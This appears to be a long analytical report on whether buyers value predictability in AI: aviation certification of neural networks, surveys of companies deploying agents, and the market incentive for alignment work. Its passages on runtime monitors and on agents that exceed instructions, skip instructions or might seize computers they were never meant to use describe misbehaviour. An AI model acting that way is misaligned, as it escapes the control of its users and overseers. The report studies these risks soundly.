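The harder problem is showing what the network will do with inputs nobody has tested. A developer can write a requirement for how often a network must correctly recognize runways in camera images. The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies and adds. The network's ability to recognize a runway comes from its parameters, which it learned from training images, and no engineer can match a given parameter to a requirement.

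Test coverage is also almost useless as evidence. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single image can run all of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a developer could reach 100% coverage with one test. Full coverage at level A would catch the mistyped "or" in the thrust reverser program, but it wouldn't show that the runway network can recognize a second runway.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as calling "black box" systems unsuitable for uses in which people can't follow how the systems reach a decision. An industry contributor to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, however, says pilots don't care whether software is a neural network as long as it works and alerts them when it fails. That reasonably describes what a pilot needs, but someone still has to establish how often the software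 works and whether its alerts are reliable. DO-178C gives developers of conventional software an accepted way to show much of this from the code, but there is no equivalent for neural networks.

### What regulators accept now

EASA classifies AI by how much it does without people. This classification is separate from the five software levels. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 AI as helping people and Level 2 AI as acting under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A Level 1 tool could still be critical if a pilot relied on its advice in an emergency.

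EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. Its main addition to the usual process is "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model works well enough on new data. Developers have to document where the data came from, test the model on separate data, and show that it performs no worse on the aircraft's hardware than on the training computers. If they later change that hardware, they have to work out which evidence they need to produce again.

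In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The proposal does not make approval routine for Level 3 systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and none in software at level A or B.

Binding rules will take longer. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and accepted public comments until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA still had to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

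The FAA is working from individual applications instead. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap warns that a learning system may become less safe as it changes, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The first approvals will therefore be for frozen models. AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, thinks existing certification will largely suit learned AI. Its members would save money if it did. However, earlier industry studies cited by Bezzecchi and colleagues concluded that the traditional methods were not enough on their own.

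One early case is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because it is only level D, with a pilot deciding whether to follow the advice. The FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with FAA rules, based on its training data, intended operating conditions and test results. The conventional algorithm probably helped too, because Collins could compare the network's answers with known ones, whereas a network that recognizes runways has no conventional algorithm to copy.

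A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The draft in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) excludes levels A and B and any model that learns while in use. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

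Publishing the standard may not settle what developers have to show. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements such as the expected error, the confidence in each output and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Buyers could use these to judge where a model is likely to fail, which they couldn't do from a record of careful development.

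EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also lets a company keep using its processes from the previous version of the standard on new projects. The processes must have no known deficiencies, and the company must already have used them for certified software at the same level or higher. A company that has developed conventional software for twenty years can often meet these conditions, but one building its first neural network has no such history.

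### Replacing a collision avoidance table with a network

Airborne collision avoidance is the best-studied case of what a developer would have to prove. Airliners carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA has sponsored a family of successors called ACAS X, including ACAS Xu, a version for drones that can also advise turns.

ACAS X looks up its advice in tables that engineers computed in advance. The engineers modeled how aircraft move and assigned a large penalty to a collision and small ones to unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards from possible collisions to find the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the system finds the current situation in the tables and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

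One ACAS Xu table held five numbers, one for each possible piece of advice, for each of about 120 million situations. At four bytes per number, it took up 2.4 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at Stanford therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. A later version used 45 networks, each with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs. Each network has 13,305 parameters, so all 45 fit into about 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the space. In the researchers' simulations, the networks also made collision avoidance safer and more efficient.

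At 1,000 situations a second, a computer could compare the networks with all 120 million table entries in about 33 hours. But a real encounter usually falls between entries. A system using the table can blend the nearest entries, which keeps the result between values engineers have already checked. A network could match the table at every entry and still give strange advice between them. Its five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, so nobody can test them all.

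In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove how a network behaves for every input in a range. Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Once the program assumes which combination of units outputs zero, the rest of the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, but Reluplex can rule out huge numbers of them together.

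The researchers checked ten properties. One was that a network should never report no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds. They proved most of the properties, ran out of time in some cases and found an input that violated one. Ordinary testing could easily have missed that input. The developer can now retrain the network or keep the table for that region of inputs.

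Ten properties are still far from a full specification. A developer would have to show that the networks' advice is always as safe as the table's, or close enough, and then simulate many encounters to see what happens when pilots respond late or sensors are slightly wrong. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft computer rounds its results, which could change the advice when two options have nearly equal scores.

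Even complete proof might not be enough for certification at present, because collision avoidance software for airliners is usually level B, which EASA's initial limits and the draft joint standard both exclude. An aircraft maker that wants ACAS X would have to fit more memory or use a smaller table. The main cost of predictability would then be that hardware, though the maker would also give up any improvement the networks would have brought.

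### Letting a simple function take over

Runtime assurance lets developers use a complex function without foreseeing everything it might do. A monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second. If the complex function is about to take the aircraft outside safe limits, a simpler function takes over. The developer has to verify the monitor, the simple function and the switch between them to a high standard, but can accept less certainty about the complex function.

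Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay at least 100 metres above the ground. The simple function can only level off, at 5 metres per second squared, and takes one second to react. If the drone is descending at v metres per second, it will lose

v + v²/10

metres before it levels off. At 20 metres per second, that is 60 metres, so the monitor has to take over at 160 metres. At 40 metres per second, it is 200 metres, so the takeover point is 300. If the altitude reading could be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor has to act 10 metres higher in each case.

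The buyer keeps most of the network's capability but cannot use the space below the takeover point, even where the network would have flown there safely. A stronger recovery function would reduce this loss. If the drone could level off at 10 metres per second squared, it would need only 120 metres to do so at the higher speed, and the takeover point would fall from 300 metres to 220. A firm may therefore get more from a complex system by improving the simple one.

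US Air Force F-16s have used a similar arrangement since 2014, with the pilot in place of the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. The software's designers had to predict when it would be too late to recover, but not why a pilot might fail to act.

The method works less well if the monitor can't measure the error. If a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the aircraft may stay within every limit on speed and height until it lands in the wrong place. To detect the mistake, the monitor would need its own source of information, such as a satellite position and a map. In other cases there may be no simple, safe action to switch to. A drone can level off or land, but an airliner about to touch down in strong wind has fewer options.

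Adding a monitor may not make the network much easier to certify. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't let developers lower a machine learning component's level just because it is part of a larger system. The developer would have to show that the monitor protects against the network's failures and that one fault can't disable both. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which assessed runtime assurance and other methods, concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in standards and certification.

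### What aviation purchases can reveal

An airline can't order an airliner controlled by an unapproved neural network, so its purchase of a conventional one reflects the regulator's preference more than its own. The airline might want the same caution without any rule, since a crash could ruin it. But it would have to buy a conventional airliner even if it considered the rule excessive, just as lenders had to buy Classic FICO whether they liked it or not.

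Aircraft makers have more choice, because they can often meet a requirement in several ways. For the A380, Airbus used a form of Ethernet called AFDX, which limits how much each data stream may send so that engineers can calculate the longest possible delay. A stream that may send one packet of up to 1,518 bytes every 2 milliseconds is limited to about 6 megabits a second on a 100-megabit connection, even when the rest of the connection is idle. Airbus clearly wanted predictable timing enough to give up some flexibility for it. But predictable timing also makes an aircraft easier to certify, so it is hard to know how much flexibility Airbus would have given up without the certification rules.

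Military requirements are better evidence of what buyers choose, because governments generally approve their own military aircraft. The 2005 programming rules for the F-35 fighter forbid software to request new memory after it has started up, partly because such requests can cause "non-deterministic delays", so programmers lose a common and convenient technique. The FACE standard, which US military tenders have cited, restricts the operating system functions that safety-critical programs may use. Its general-purpose profile allows non-deterministic behaviour where the system can tolerate it. These documents show that military programmes ask for determinism in some functions but not others.

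The people who approve a military aircraft usually don't pay for it, so even these requirements may not reflect what the purchasing office would choose. Armed forces may also accept more uncertainty than airlines in return for capability. Military Aerospace's *Estimating the effort and cost of a DO-254 program*, on the related standard for electronic hardware, reports that military programmes typically need less certification effort, partly because audits take up so much time in civil programmes. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports that the French manufacturer has tested two AI algorithms in the Rafale's cockpit, looking ahead to a version of the aircraft planned for the 2030s, but a test flight years before delivery doesn't show what an air force will accept in service.

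Amateur aircraft builders in the US may install cockpit displays that the FAA hasn't certified, and many do, often getting more features for less money. In 2016 the FAA began to let owners of some certified light aircraft install one of these displays too. This suggests that the rule, rather than the owners' caution, had kept the displays out of those aircraft. But the displays may also be popular because they cost less, and a private owner risks far fewer lives than an airline.

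Airlines' preferences would be clearest in their purchases of software that doesn't need certification. EASA says that tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks their output, and this exception could cover some maintenance and planning software. An airline's tender for such a tool might require identical results from identical data, or the right to refuse updates. If the airline then paid more for a tool that met those terms, or chose it over a more accurate one, that would show that the airline itself valued predictability.

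## Company surveys and case reports on AI agents

Most companies that deploy AI agents don't need a regulator's approval first, so their choices are better evidence of voluntary demand for predictability than the choices of airlines or mortgage lenders. In the most detailed study of these companies, most teams used one of the strongest models they could get and then limited what it could do.

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many results are based on far fewer answers.

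| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether the output is right | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviews |
| The team uses a closed-source model | 85% | 20 interviews |
| The team has no standard set of test cases | 75% | 20 interviews |

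In a fixed workflow, the team sets the order of the tasks and the agent decides only how to do each one. For example, an agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates system failures and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it kept that agent in an isolated test environment.

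Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". The teams clearly gave up autonomy, but it is less clear that they gave up capability, because the researchers did not compare restricted agents with unrestricted versions of the same agents. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job, it will complete 90% of ten-step jobs but only 61% of 50-step jobs. If a person checks the work every ten steps and corrects any mistake, the company pays for five checks on each 50-step job, but the agent and the person together finish more of these jobs than the agent would alone.

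Interviewees said some teams also limited steps because of the complexity of the problem and the time an agent takes, in addition to the difficulty of predicting what it will plan. A team that stops its agent after ten steps because users won't wait longer isn't giving up capability for predictability.

Few of these restrictions seem to come from regulation. When 29 respondents ranked their challenges, 11 put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability but also speed and the ability to handle more users. Five put compliance and user trust first, and only one chose transparency and governance, which includes explainability. In five of the 20 interview cases, though, the agent could do less because it had to work with older systems and meet their security and compliance requirements.

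The sample does not represent companies in general well. Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks and events about agents, and studied only systems that had reached at least the pilot stage. Their co-authors include employees of IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their funders include Amazon, Google and SAP, which all sell AI products. Pan and colleagues advise readers to use the results as evidence of how teams work rather than as estimates of how common each practice is.

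### Strong models inside tight limits

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed-source models, whose developers don't publish the parameters. Ten teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were among the best models available at the time. Engineers tested the most powerful models they could get and chose by results on their own task. They could afford this because running the model cost very little compared with paying the medical professionals or senior engineers whose time it saved.

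The three teams with open-source models chose them because of cost or because rules prevented them from sharing sensitive data. Pan and colleagues don't list predictability as a reason. By contrast, the two IBM researchers found small models more consistent and recommended them for regulated work.

Two of the teams had a second model score the confidence of each answer. They sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. These teams have no reason to buy a weaker model, like the bank whose loan officer checks a strong model's output.

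Organizations still got most of the benefit of using agents despite these limits. Among survey respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Many of these agents took minutes to respond, but interviewees said this was still at least ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague.

### When an upgrade breaks the workflow

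Some teams kept older models after better ones came out because they had written their instructions and tests around how one model behaved, and these could fail with a new model. In a hypothetical example, a company's software reads the first line of a model's answer as the customer's account number. A newer model begins with a greeting, so the software looks up the greeting as an account number and the agent stops working, even though the new model may be better in every other way.

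Pan and colleagues describe one such case, in which a team with a software development agent ran older models alongside newer ones. This shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Because the team used both, it hadn't rejected the newer models in favour of the familiar ones.

Other choices suggest that teams expect to upgrade often. Fourteen of the 20 used models without further training on their own data. Interviewees said that such training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the model changed. A company that planned to keep the same model for five years would have much less reason to worry about repeating the training.

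A company can protect itself from sudden changes by pinning a version, which means requesting one exact version of a model from the supplier instead of the newest. It can then test a new version before switching, as long as the supplier keeps the old one available. But 15 of the 20 teams had no standard set of test cases, so they would have struggled to find out in advance what an upgrade would break. They relied on user feedback and on trials that gave different versions to different users.

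A company may skip an upgrade because retesting costs too much. Suppose each new model saves a company another $3,000 a month in corrections, but adapting and retesting the agent costs $15,000 each time. If a new model comes out every four months, an upgrade saves only $12,000 before the next one arrives, so the company would save more by skipping every second model. Good automatic tests might cut the cost to $5,000, which would make every upgrade worthwhile.

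There seem to be no good public figures on how many companies pin model versions or how quickly they upgrade. Model developers could find out from their own records by checking how much customers still use an old version six months after a better one is released. They would also have to separate customers who tested the new version and rejected it from those who hadn't tested it yet.

### Salesforce and Vivint's missed surveys

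The best-known case report concerns Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service and offers a platform, Agentforce, for building AI agents. In October 2025, 12,000 of its more than 150,000 customers were using Agentforce, according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025). Nancy Xu, a Salesforce vice-president, told Tech Brew that making agents predictable at scale was a major focus.

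In December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*.

Wallstreetcn's *Salesforce executives say "trust in large models has declined"* (2025), which summarizes The Information's report, gives the fullest public account of what had gone wrong. Agentforce's chief technology officer said models began to leave out instructions when given more than eight. Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't, for unclear reasons. Vivint and Salesforce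 then set up "deterministic triggers", fixed rules that send the survey every time.

Vivint probably gave up no capability by using a fixed rule to send a survey at the end of a conversation. The task requires no judgment, so a rule does it better and more cheaply than a language model. The case is good evidence that Vivint wanted consistency, but not that it would accept a worse product to get it.

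Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night*, a customer story on the company's website, describes the early problems differently. The agent didn't reliably transfer customers to a person when they asked, and it sometimes assumed what their feedback was instead of requesting it. Engineers dealt with both problems by monitoring real conversations and rewriting the agent's instructions. The story doesn't mention the survey triggers, so it may describe a separate problem. Vivint still expanded its use of the agent. Salesforce says the agent resolved 20% of cases without a person, and that Vivint was preparing to use it for phone calls, which make up 80% of its contact with customers.

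### How fixed rules keep an agent on task

Another problem was "drift", in which an agent loses track of its goal when a customer changes the subject. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a home builder whose agent helps people fill out an inquiry form. If someone asks about the weather in Austin, the agent may answer and then fail to return to the form.

Salesforce's solution is to divide the job into small tasks and specify which task may follow which. Ordinary software tracks where the conversation is in this plan, so the model doesn't have to. In the home builder's case, the software could record that the customer has given a name but no phone number. The model can still chat about the weather, but the software then returns it to asking for the phone number.

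Companies can also write fixed rules in a language called Agent Script. Suppose a customer writes, "This kettle is useless and I want my money back." The language model identifies this as a refund request. A fixed rule checks that the purchase was less than 30 days ago and sends the money, and the model writes a polite reply. Two customers with the same purchase date will get the same decision however they word their requests, provided the model interprets both correctly. If it mistakes one request for a complaint about delivery, the software will follow the wrong procedure.

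Salesforce argues that companies had often confined their agents to simple questions because they couldn't trust the agents with anything sensitive. If that is right, restricting agents with fixed rules may let a company use AI for more of its work. For example, a bank that won't let a language model issue refunds might let one take refund requests if a rule controls the payment.

Rules can also be too strict. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's own service agent began recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company decided that the added predictability did not justify the lost usefulness, and replaced the ban with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering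 whom it worked for.

### Salesforce's reply and its interests

Salesforce told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that The Information's framing was an oversimplification. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, said the aim was more control over how agents work, and that language models remained important for conversation and flexible reasoning. But he also said that "90% consistency is not okay" in industries such as finance and healthcare. Salesforce wrote in its year-end statement, *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025), that adding determinism "isn't a step back for AI".

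The two accounts agree on most of what Salesforce did. It used fixed rules for more decisions and kept language models for the rest. The accounts disagree about whether this is a loss of trust, but that disagreement matters less for judging what customers will buy.

Cost was another reason for the change. Harikrishnan (2025), in *Salesforce Refines Agentforce Strategy as Enterprise AI Moves From Experimentation to Scale*, notes that language models are an expensive way to carry out instructions that simple software can handle. (The article was updated with input from a Salesforce spokesperson.)

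Salesforce has a clear interest in saying that language models aren't enough on their own, because it sells the rules, data connections and controls that go around them. Fewer companies would need Agentforce if they could get dependable agents directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Agentforce runs partly on OpenAI's models, and stories about missed surveys don't help sell it, so the specific failures are more believable than the general claim that every company needs a product like Agentforce.

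### What Salesforce did in 2026

Salesforce continued to work with frontier models in 2026. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that lets Claude work with a customer's Salesforce data under the customer's existing rules. In December it launched a similar connection to ChatGPT, according to Wheatley (2026). A Salesforce executive said that customers' existing permissions and controls would carry over. Customers can therefore switch to a stronger model without rebuilding their restrictions.

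In June, Salesforce (2026) also agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, a customer service company with its own, more specialized model, Apex. Salesforce says Apex resolves more customer queries than the leading general-purpose models. Salesforce has an interest in praising its own purchase, but if the claim is true, a company that chooses Apex over a frontier model gives up no capability, like one that chose the mid-priced configuration in the invoice test.

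Agentforce sales were on track for more than $500 million a year in December 2025, and by August 2026 Salesforce put the product's annual recurring revenue at about $1.2 billion, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*. But the same article describes a survey of Salesforce's partners by the investment bank TD Cowen, in which only a third saw strong interest in Agentforce at the time. TD Cowen called adoption "subdued", and partners mentioned customers' poorly organized data and the immaturity of the agents.

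Salesforce's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter the company reported in December, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). These figures don't show whether the fixed rules caused the growth. Customers may have bought more because the rules made agents dependable, because the models improved, or because Salesforce's sales staff pushed the product harder.

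### Surveys from companies that sell a solution

Several vendors have published larger surveys about trust in agents, and the results tend to support the case for the vendor's own products. Workato, which sells software for connecting and coordinating business systems, worked with Harvard Business Review to survey more than 600 technology leaders. Kulp (2025) reports in *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* that 6% fully trusted agents to run essential business processes from start to finish. Another 43% trusted them only with routine tasks, and 8% didn't trust them with business operations at all.

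A manager who would never let an agent run payroll alone may still want the best available model to prepare it. The obstacles respondents mentioned most were security and privacy (31%), output quality (23%) and business processes that weren't ready for automation (22%). A more predictable model would help with some of these, but it wouldn't make a company's processes ready for automation.

Sinch, which sells messaging and calling infrastructure to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. According to *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74% of their organizations had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launching it. The most common trigger was the exposure of customer data. In 16% of cases, the company couldn't work out what had gone wrong, a problem more closely related to predictability.

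Most of the organizations (62%) had agents in use, even though 74% had withdrawn one. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 36% had withdrawn one agent and were still running another. Among organizations with the most mature controls, the share that had withdrawn an agent was higher, at 81%. Sinch's explanation is that these organizations notice failures sooner, but they may also have more agents. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of being withdrawn, a company with five agents has a 23% chance of withdrawing at least one, while a company with 25 has a 72% chance.

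Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, also found that satisfaction with that infrastructure predicted success better than spending or mature controls did, a result that favors its own business. Salesforce, which sells agents, surveyed 3,075 customer service professionals and found that agents had become mainstream and that customer satisfaction had improved more than any other measure. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but none of them is strong evidence of what companies would give up for predictability.

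### What companies spend

Companies continue to spend on AI despite their stated caution. In Workato's survey, 86% of respondents expected their companies to invest more in agents over the next two years, and in Sinch's, 98% were increasing their investment in AI in 2026. Benjamin Todd calculates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

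That is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to buy from the developers of the most capable models, but it doesn't show which models the customers used. Both companies also sell smaller, cheaper models, and the total includes individuals who pay for a chatbot at home. A company could also be spending heavily on a frontier model to write code, where tests catch many of the errors, while not using AI to deal with customers.

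Agentforce's $1.2 billion is about 1% of the $100 billion, but this ratio understates how much companies care about control relative to capability, because most don't buy their controls from Salesforce. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote their own software around the model, so much of what they spent on predictability went to engineers' pay. Sinch reports that engineering teams spend most of their time building and maintaining safety infrastructure, which it calls a "guardrail tax". Even if the true share is half as large, companies may be spending a great deal on predictability that never appears as a purchase.

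### Whether restrictions loosen as models improve

If companies restrict agents because the agents make mistakes, better models should lead to looser restrictions. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right improves to 99.9%, it can complete 100 steps in a row as reliably as it used to complete ten. A company that accepted the earlier level of risk could then check the agent's work a tenth as often.

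Salesforce expects companies to loosen their limits on AI agents over time. *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares today's agents to interns who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable. Tredger (2026), in *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*, similarly describes customers starting with an agent built for one job and giving it more complex work later. Pan and colleagues are more doubtful. They think human involvement, which currently makes up for weak testing and missing expertise, could last as a deliberate part of the design.

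Salesforce's newer products show movement both toward predictability and toward giving agents more freedom. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company released seven ready-made agents, along with software that lets an agent pursue a goal for weeks. The first agent to use this software, Hunter, finds and contacts potential customers. A salesperson can ask it to rescue at-risk deals before the end of the quarter, and it makes a plan and works out which actions need approval. Hunter has much more freedom than most of the agents in the 2025 survey had. But it was still in a pilot, and Rijo notes that Salesforce didn't explain in its announcement how customers would limit what Hunter could do alone.

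Another of the seven, Marshall, handles back-office work such as supply chains. Salesforce promotes the agent's deterministic execution and its record of every action. A wrong order for 10,000 parts is worse than an embarrassing sales email, because it is expensive and may be hard to cancel. Companies may therefore loosen their limits first where mistakes do less harm, and keep them elsewhere even with the same model.

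These products are better evidence of what Salesforce thinks it can sell than of how customers use them. Repeating the 2025 survey would be more informative, since the models in it are now more than a year old. If far fewer than 68% of systems now stopped within ten steps, and the drop also appeared among companies that already used agents in 2025, better models would be a likely cause.

Some restrictions will probably remain no matter how good the models become. Vivint has no reason to hand the survey decision back to a language model, because a fixed rule already sends the survey every time and costs less to run.

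## What buyers' demand does for the incentive to do alignment work

Alignment work aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. If companies pay for systems whose behaviour they can predict, and alignment work makes behaviour easier to predict, developers should be able to profit from alignment work. This argument is fairly strong for work whose results a customer can see and use, but weak for work meant to prevent hidden misbehaviour or harm to outsiders.

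### The commercial case

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in December 2025 that the AI market partly regulates itself. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. In her view, a company that has built its daily work around a model that rarely makes things up has no reason to switch to one that does so more often. She also compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests, which can win over buyers if the maker then improves the car.

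Some customers seem to have behaved this way. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that businesses value trust and reliability. Kahn's more useful evidence comes from a Salesforce executive, who had less reason than Anthropic to praise Claude. The executive said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

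Buyers can create an incentive for alignment work without caring about alignment. Suppose a retailer wants an agent that cancels only the orders it was asked to cancel. To supply one, a developer has to find out why agents exceed their instructions and train them not to. The same methods might later stop a far more capable model from taking control of computers it was never meant to use. Research costs about the same however many models it helps, so the retailer and other customers could pay for most of the work that makes the later model safe.

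But Kahn also reports that Claude has won business customers largely by performing better. Microsoft, for example, adopted Claude for some office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better than OpenAI's models. Most companies were willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. These customers were paying for capability, and some of what Anthropic calls reliability is capability too. Its head of the Americas said customers ask whether the model does what they told it to do, which an ordinary accuracy test partly measures.

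Dario Amodei also told a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic's safety work made already intense commercial pressure harder to bear, according to Fortune (2026). Both of his statements can be true if some safety work brings in customers and their spending has to cover the rest.

### What buyers' choices reveal about the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, time or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. A developer might delay a release to run more tests, or assign researchers to study misbehaviour instead of improving the product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that a safer product can perform worse, like a self-driving car with a lower top speed, and that a developer may turn down profitable projects.

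The alignment tax is negative for some work. A model that follows instructions more closely is more useful, so a developer would train it to do so even if it had no interest in alignment. The commercial argument matters most where the tax is positive.

The capability that buyers give up for predictability does not by itself show how much they would give up for alignment. Suppose a bank gives up two percentage points of accuracy for a model it can explain. It gets something specific in return, such as reasons it can give to applicants. It would accept the same loss for alignment only if alignment brought a benefit it valued as much.

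A buyer may also have been willing to give up far more capability for predictability than it did. The insurer in the earlier example earned up to $4,800 more with the less accurate system, so it would have accepted an even less accurate one. Where a rule leaves buyers no choice, as with Classic FICO, the capability they give up is almost no evidence of how much they would give up voluntarily.

Another problem is that the developer bears the alignment tax first and then has to recover it from buyers who will pay for predictability. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers who each pay $1 million a year. Alignment work would cost it $30 million a year and make its model slightly less capable. Half the customers value the added predictability enough to pay 8% more, which brings in $40 million. But if 20 of the others leave for a more capable rival, the developer loses $20 million in sales and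 ends up $10 million worse off, even though half its customers were willing to give up some capability for predictability.

Delay is even harder to compare, because the measurements from lending and medicine don't include what a developer loses by releasing a model two months after its rival. Askell and colleagues argue that this loss can be large if the first company to market gains data, talent and customers who find it hard to switch. They acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. If that is true of AI, a cautious developer loses less by releasing later than the first-mover argument suggests.

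### Access controls as a substitute

A company that wants to avoid damage from its AI system can buy a better-behaved model or limit what any model can reach. In Choi's model of AI and cyber risk, if capability (θ) and readiness (μ) are both 2, halving the severity of attacks (λ) from 2 to 1 raises the firm's value from 0.5 to about 2.36. The firm would therefore pay up to about 1.86 for anything that halves λ.

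Choi is writing about access controls, not better-behaved models. But an agent that exceeds its instructions could do the same kind of damage as an outside attacker, and the same controls would limit that damage. If the controls cost 0.4, the firm won't pay a developer more than 0.4 for a model that limits the damage equally well. The developer can then earn only about a fifth of what its work would be worth to a firm with no alternative.

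Many companies have barely begun to control what their AI systems can access. Choi cites an IBM report in which 97% of organizations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI, and a survey in which only 22% applied such controls consistently. These companies could probably reduce their risk a good deal with controls before they needed a better-behaved model. However, Choi also argues that controls become disproportionately expensive to tighten, so a firm may reasonably leave some risk in place, and developers could earn money by selling models that reduce it.

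Controls don't always make good behaviour less valuable to a firm, either. Suppose controls reduce λ to 1 and a better-behaved model then halves it again, to 0.5. The firm's value rises from 2.36 to 4.5, a gain of 2.14. The firm would pay slightly more for the better-behaved model after installing the controls than before, because it uses AI more widely and has more to protect.

Customers who already use access controls have reason to pay for alignment only if it prevents damage that the controls don't. If an agent can't open the payroll file, a model that would have left the file alone prevents no further damage. But an agent that runs the payroll has to open the file, and access rules can't ensure that it pays the right people. Customers have the strongest reason to pay for alignment when a control that blocked the harm would also block the job. If companies give agents more freedom, more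 of the agents' work will be of this kind.

### Misbehaviour that buyers cannot see

Buyers can judge some of what alignment work produces by using the AI system, but some of it is what economists call a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repair is a credence good because a driver may never learn whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still working.

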